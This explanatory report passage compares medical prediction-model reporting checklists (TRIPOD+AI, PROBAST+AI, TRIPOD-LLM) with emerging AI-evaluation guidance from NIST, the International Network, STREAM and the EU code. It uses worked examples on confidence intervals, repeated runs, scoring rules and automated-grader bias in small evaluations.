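Item 23a requires performance estimates "with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups". In a small study, the subgroup intervals are very wide. If 20 of the 60 patients were over 70 and the model predicted 17 of their outcomes correctly, the Wilson interval would be 64% to 95%. Reporting that interval would at least stop readers from concluding that the model works equally well for older patients.

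A shorter checklist for abstracts requires the numbers of patients and events, the method of internal validation, and performance with confidence intervals. Many people read only the abstract, so an accuracy of 85% reported without these details is most likely to mislead there.

### What the invented team would disclose

Suppose the team chose its three predictors before seeing the outcomes, tuned nothing and ran five-fold cross-validation once. A compliant report would contain the following:

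| Item | What the team would report | What readers still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 10, sample size | All 60 patients treated in one year, with no calculation beforehand | How accurate the model would be if fitted to the recommended 255 patients |
| 12a, use of the data | All 60 used for fitting and testing, never both at once | How the model would do on an entirely separate group |
| 9a and 12c, model building | Three predictors fixed in advance, logistic regression, no tuning, five folds | Whether the team tried other models and left them out |
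| 12d, variation across sites | One clinic, so no comparison is possible | How accurate the model is elsewhere |
| 21, patients and events in each analysis | 60 patients and 12 deaths, with nine or ten deaths in each training set | Whether these 12 deaths are typical |
| 22, full model | The intercept and three weights | Whether this is one of the better models that the procedure can produce |
| 23a, performance | Accuracy 85% (74% to 92%), C-statistic 0.80 (0.64 to 0.96) | How much wider the intervals should be to allow for the training data |

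Unlike the 85% figure alone, the report would let readers compare the model's accuracy with the 80% that comes from predicting survival for everyone, and apply the model to their own patients. They could also see that the whole model depends on 12 deaths and that the team recruited less than a quarter of the patients it needed.

Models that the team tried but didn't report are harder to detect. Item 12c applies to every approach the team used, but readers can't tell from the paper whether any were left out. In the earlier example of ten equally good pipelines, publishing only the best one raised the reported accuracy by six to nine percentage points. A public protocol written before the analysis would expose the omission, because readers could compare it with the paper. Items 18c and 18d cover the protocol and registration, but authors can comply by stating that they prepared no protocol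 and didn't register the study.

Item 23a also leaves the choice of interval to the authors. The team could comply by reporting the overly narrow interval of 79% to 91% that it gets from the spread of results across its five folds, so readers need to check how an interval was calculated as well as its values.

### Judging the study itself

TRIPOD+AI covers how a study is described. Collins and colleagues say that the checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool" and send readers to PROBAST for that purpose. PROBAST, published in 2019, is a set of questions for judging how likely it is that a study's methods distorted its results. The questions cover the choice of patients, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis, and the assessor rates the risk of bias in each area as low, high or unclear.

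PROBAST+AI, the 2025 successor to PROBAST, also covers machine learning. It assesses the quality of a model's development (16 questions) separately from the risk of bias in its evaluation (18 questions), which the older tool combined. A reviewer can therefore rate a model as poorly developed but its evaluation as having a low risk of bias.

The invented study could satisfy TRIPOD+AI in full and still do badly on PROBAST, because 12 deaths are too few for three predictors. A PROBAST assessment also depends on complete reporting. If a paper leaves out how its authors chose the predictors, an assessor can only answer "unclear", however good the study was.

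TRIPOD-LLM, also from 2025, extends the reporting checklist to medical studies that use large language models, for example to summarize patient records or answer clinical questions. Collins and colleagues did not consider such models when they developed TRIPOD+AI, although they expect many of its principles to apply. TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study or task. Neither checklist was designed for developers testing whether a general-purpose model can carry out a cyberattack.

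### Has TRIPOD changed anything?

The evidence that the 2015 TRIPOD checklist improved reporting is weak. In 2020, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues compared 70 papers published in high-impact medical journals before and after TRIPOD. The earlier papers reported 74% of the checklist items and the later ones 76%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to +7 percentage points, so a small improvement is possible, but a large one in those journals and years is unlikely.

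Other reviews found lower compliance. Heus and colleagues examined 146 publications from just before TRIPOD and found that the median publication met 44% of the items. Andaur Navarro and colleagues examined 152 machine-learning studies from 2018 and 2019 and found a median of 39%. This does not show that reporting got worse, because the later review covered only machine learning, which the 2015 items fit less well. Reviewers also differ in how strictly they score items, which probably explains much of the gap between 44% and 74%.

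Model performance was among the worst-reported items in both reviews. Heus and colleagues found that it was fully reported for 14% of models, and Andaur Navarro and colleagues for about 6%. These figures are low partly because a paper had to give several measures with their confidence intervals to count as complete. Even so, readers who want to know how uncertain an accuracy figure is will often have to calculate the interval themselves.

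All these studies concern the 2015 version, so they can't show whether TRIPOD+AI works better. Collins and colleagues want journals to require a completed checklist and enforce it during peer review, and funders to require a reporting plan. Without such requirements, even a better checklist may have as little effect as the old one.

One criticism of reporting standards is that complete reporting does not improve a worthless study. A team could fit 50 predictors to 60 patients, describe every step and truthfully write that it followed TRIPOD+AI. Some readers would take that statement as a sign of quality, so following the checklist would make a bad model look better.

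Collins and colleagues reply that poor reporting can hide flaws that would harm patients if doctors used the model. If a paper states that the team fitted 50 predictors to 12 deaths, a competent reader can dismiss the model in a minute. If the paper leaves this out, that reader may spend days trying to find out, or may trust the model. This is a good defence of reporting standards, but it depends on someone competent reading the report, so a journal that checks only whether the form is complete gets little of the benefit.

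A checklist could also improve the study itself if the team knows beforehand that it will have to justify its sample size. Collins and colleagues recommend using TRIPOD+AI early in the writing process, but by then the invented team has already recruited its 60 patients. The separate TRIPOD guidance on study protocols is more promising because it applies while the team can still recruit more patients or decide not to build a model.

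### Guidance for AI evaluations

Reporting is less developed in AI evaluation. A 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, cited by Arawjo, found that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Several bodies have since published guidance, but all of it is newer than TRIPOD and none has as detailed a numbered checklist.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software rather than a person scores the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and mainly intended for technical staff who test AI systems. They fall into three groups: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period ended on 31 March 2026. The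 International Network's guide, published in July, still relied on the initial draft.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the practices in detail. The NIST draft distinguishes variation in a model's answers to the same item from variation due to the choice of items, which is also the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. It warns that the analysis may not account for other influences, such as prompt format. It also recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing "both aggregate statistics and item-level results".

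Item-level results are especially useful for small tests. Suppose two models each score 85% over five runs on the same 60 items. Model X solves the same 51 items on every run and fails the other nine. Model Y has an 85% chance of solving each item on each run.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 85% |
| Items solved in all five runs | 51 | About 27 |
| Items never solved | 9 | Almost certainly none |
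| Standard error for generalized accuracy | 4.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Standard error for benchmark accuracy | 0 | 2.1 points |

These differences are lost when a report gives only the average. Engineers could examine the nine items that Model X fails and perhaps avoid using it for similar tasks, but they have no equivalent list for Model Y. With item-level results, outsiders can also compare two models on the same items, account for items that come in groups, and check whether a model did suspiciously well on items known to have leaked.

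Researchers at Princeton University want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. NIST's draft presents them as an option that reduces uncertainty at extra cost. The researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually running each task five times. They found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. Their measure of reliability combines a model's consistency between runs, how well it handles changed conditions such as reworded instructions, and how well it predicts its own failures. They describe the findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks.

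New items are usually a better use of the budget than repeated runs for measuring generalized accuracy. But only repeated runs can distinguish Model X from Model Y, and when no more than 60 items exist, rerunning them may be the only way to learn more within the budget.

The Princeton researchers also found that wrong answer keys in a customer-service benchmark made models look overconfident, because models were marked wrong on tasks they had confidently and correctly solved. In a test of 60 items, three wrong keys would limit a perfect model's measured accuracy to 95%.

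### The International Network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, wrote its guide for outside evaluators who run existing tests. Besides the three-way split of items, it recommends that evaluators:

- report results with standard errors, confidence intervals or a Bayesian equivalent;
- use power analysis, where possible, to decide how many items they need;
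- run each item several times, as far as the budget allows;
- record the model version, the provider, all settings, and the settings they tried and discarded;
- keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs.

A power analysis calculates how large a test must be to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The earlier comparison of two models used 60 items but needed about 240. An evaluator who does this calculation before running the test can still look for a larger benchmark or plan to make a weaker claim.

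The Network also wants evaluators to state how they combine several attempts at the same item. This can matter more than the choice of interval. Take a model that has a 30% chance of solving each item and makes five attempts:

| How five attempts become one score | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average over the attempts | 30% |
| Item counts as solved if any attempt succeeds | 83% |
| Item counts as solved if most attempts succeed | 16% |

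All of these figures are correct. Someone who can check the answers and keep the best one may care about the 83%, while a customer who gets one answer should look at the 30%. Readers can't compare models using a report that labels all of these figures "accuracy".

The guide explicitly excludes guidance on how to interpret results or build a new evaluation. It also excludes tests of AI agents, deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessments that need a subject expert, studies of how much a model helps people, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The Network notes that many of the guide's practices also apply to agents and refers readers elsewhere for the rest.

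NIST has started to cover one of these areas, uplift, which is the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system and was the subject of the biology trial with 153 participants. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of 24 November, invites comments on draft SP 2400-801 until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US agencies must now use instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

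### STREAM and the EU code

STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, is closer to TRIPOD in purpose. It covers what AI developers publish about tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Developers should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and any human comparison group performed, and how they interpreted the results. Unlike the Network, STREAM covers interpretation, but only for one kind of risk.

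The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes beyond disclosure. As the Network notes, its Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is sound for the test as the evaluator ran it, which is different from internal validation. Leaked items or a faulty grader would undermine it. External validity means that the result also holds under real conditions, and reproducibility means that others can repeat the evaluation and get the same result.

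Disclosing that 24 of 60 items were in the training data meets a reporting standard's requirement for honesty, but it does not demonstrate internal validity, at least for a claim about unseen items.

### Which items carry over

The table compares the most relevant TRIPOD+AI items with their counterparts for a finished AI model.

| TRIPOD+AI item | Does it carry over? | In an AI evaluation | AI guidance |
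|---|---|---|---|
| 5a, source of the data and how representative they are | Unchanged | Where the items came from and which tasks they represent | Network |
| 8b, who judged subjective outcomes | In another form | Checks of an automated grader against human judgements | Network |
| 9a, choice of predictors | No counterpart | The evaluator doesn't choose any predictors | None |
| 10, sample size | In another form | Power analysis for the number of items | Network |
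| 12a, use and partition of the data | In another form | Separate items for tuning and for the reported score | Network |
| 12c, model building and tuning | In another form | Prompts, tools and settings tried | Network, STREAM |
| 12c, method for internal validation | No counterpart | Nobody refits the model | None |
| 12d, variation across hospitals | In another form | Variation across groups of items or kinds of task | Network, only through its advice to use diverse items |
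| 12e, performance measures | In another form | The measure and the rule for combining attempts | Network |
| 16, differences between development and evaluation data | In another form | Leaked items, and differences between the test and real use | Network, EU code |
| 18c and 18d, protocol and registration | Unchanged | A plan agreed before the evaluator gets the model | Network |
| 22, full model | In another form | Model version, provider and settings | Network |
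| 23a, performance with confidence intervals | Unchanged | The same | NIST draft, Network |
| 26, limitations | Unchanged | Claims qualified by what the test covered | NIST draft |

TRIPOD+AI items 9a and 12c apply in full when an evaluator fits something, such as a probe or a method for predicting a benchmark score from 50 test items. A developer who reports a probe's cross-validated AUC could use TRIPOD+AI unchanged.

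Item 22 is the hardest to apply to AI evaluations. A logistic regression with three predictors can be written on one line, and anyone can apply it to new patients. Outsiders rarely get the weights of a leading AI model, and a provider may change how it runs the model without changing the name. The Network warns that different providers may offer models with the same name but materially different capabilities. Recording the version and provider helps to explain a discrepancy later, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the test.

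Item 8b matters more in AI evaluation than it usually does in medicine. Recording whether a patient died within a year requires no judgement, but many AI tests use one language model to grade another's answers. Evaluators often defend the grader by reporting how closely it agrees with people. Arawjo shows that this isn't enough, and that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive is highest when agreement is "almost perfect".

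A grader that usually agrees with human judges can still make one model look better than it is. For example, two equally good models each answer 60 questions, and the grader disagrees with human judges on six of the 120 answers (5%). If all six errors favour the same model, that model appears to be 10 percentage points better. Adding questions makes the result more misleading, because the false difference stays the same while its confidence interval shrinks.

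Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of human grades to estimate an automated grader's bias and subtract it. Suppose the automated grader passes 51 of 60 answers. People then regrade a random 20 of them and pass 15, while the grader had passed 17 of the same 20. The estimated bias is 10 points, and the corrected score is 75% instead of 85%. If the only disagreements are the two answers the grader wrongly passed, the correction itself has a standard error of 6.7 points. A report should therefore state how many answers people graded as well as how many the automated grader did.

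### The gaps that matter for small evaluations

The most serious gap in the Network's guide is that it leaves out tests of agents and of rare misbehaviour, which are the tests most likely to rest on a handful of cases. AISI's ten attempts at a simulated network and METR's five longest tasks are both agent tests. An evaluator can apply the guide's advice to report uncertainty, but also needs to know what to count as one independent trial when each attempt has 32 steps or when only two networks exist.

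Arawjo notes that NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals without saying which methods suit small tests, and that more specific advice tends to assume large benchmarks. An evaluator could therefore follow the guidance by using the simple formula even for a perfect score, where it gives an interval of zero width. One sentence naming the Wilson interval as the default for a share of correct answers would fix this problem.

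A third weakness concerns unpublished attempts. The Network tells evaluators to keep clear records of the settings they discarded and says these records let others judge whether the test was fair, but others can do so only if they can see the records. For a small evaluation, the report should at least give the number of prompts, model versions and runs from which the evaluator chose the published result. Without that number, readers can't estimate how much of the score is due to luck.

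Preregistration would also help. As the Network describes it, evaluators write, review and approve the planned experiments and a draft report before they start work on the model. This gives them much less freedom to change the analysis after seeing a disappointing score. With 60 items, switching from one reasonable scoring rule to another can easily change the score more than a real difference between models would.

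It is also unclear who would check compliance. A medical journal can return a paper if the checklist is incomplete, although many evidently don't. AI developers often publish their own test results alongside a new model without an editor's review, and NIST's practices are voluntary. The EU code places firmer obligations on the companies that sign it.

Reporting standards also can't make evaluators disclose what they don't know. An outside evaluator without access to the training data can't say how many of the 60 items leaked into it. The solution is a different test whose items stay private, so that developers can't train on them. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov. Because outsiders can't inspect private items, the operator has to report their number, origin and grading with particular care.
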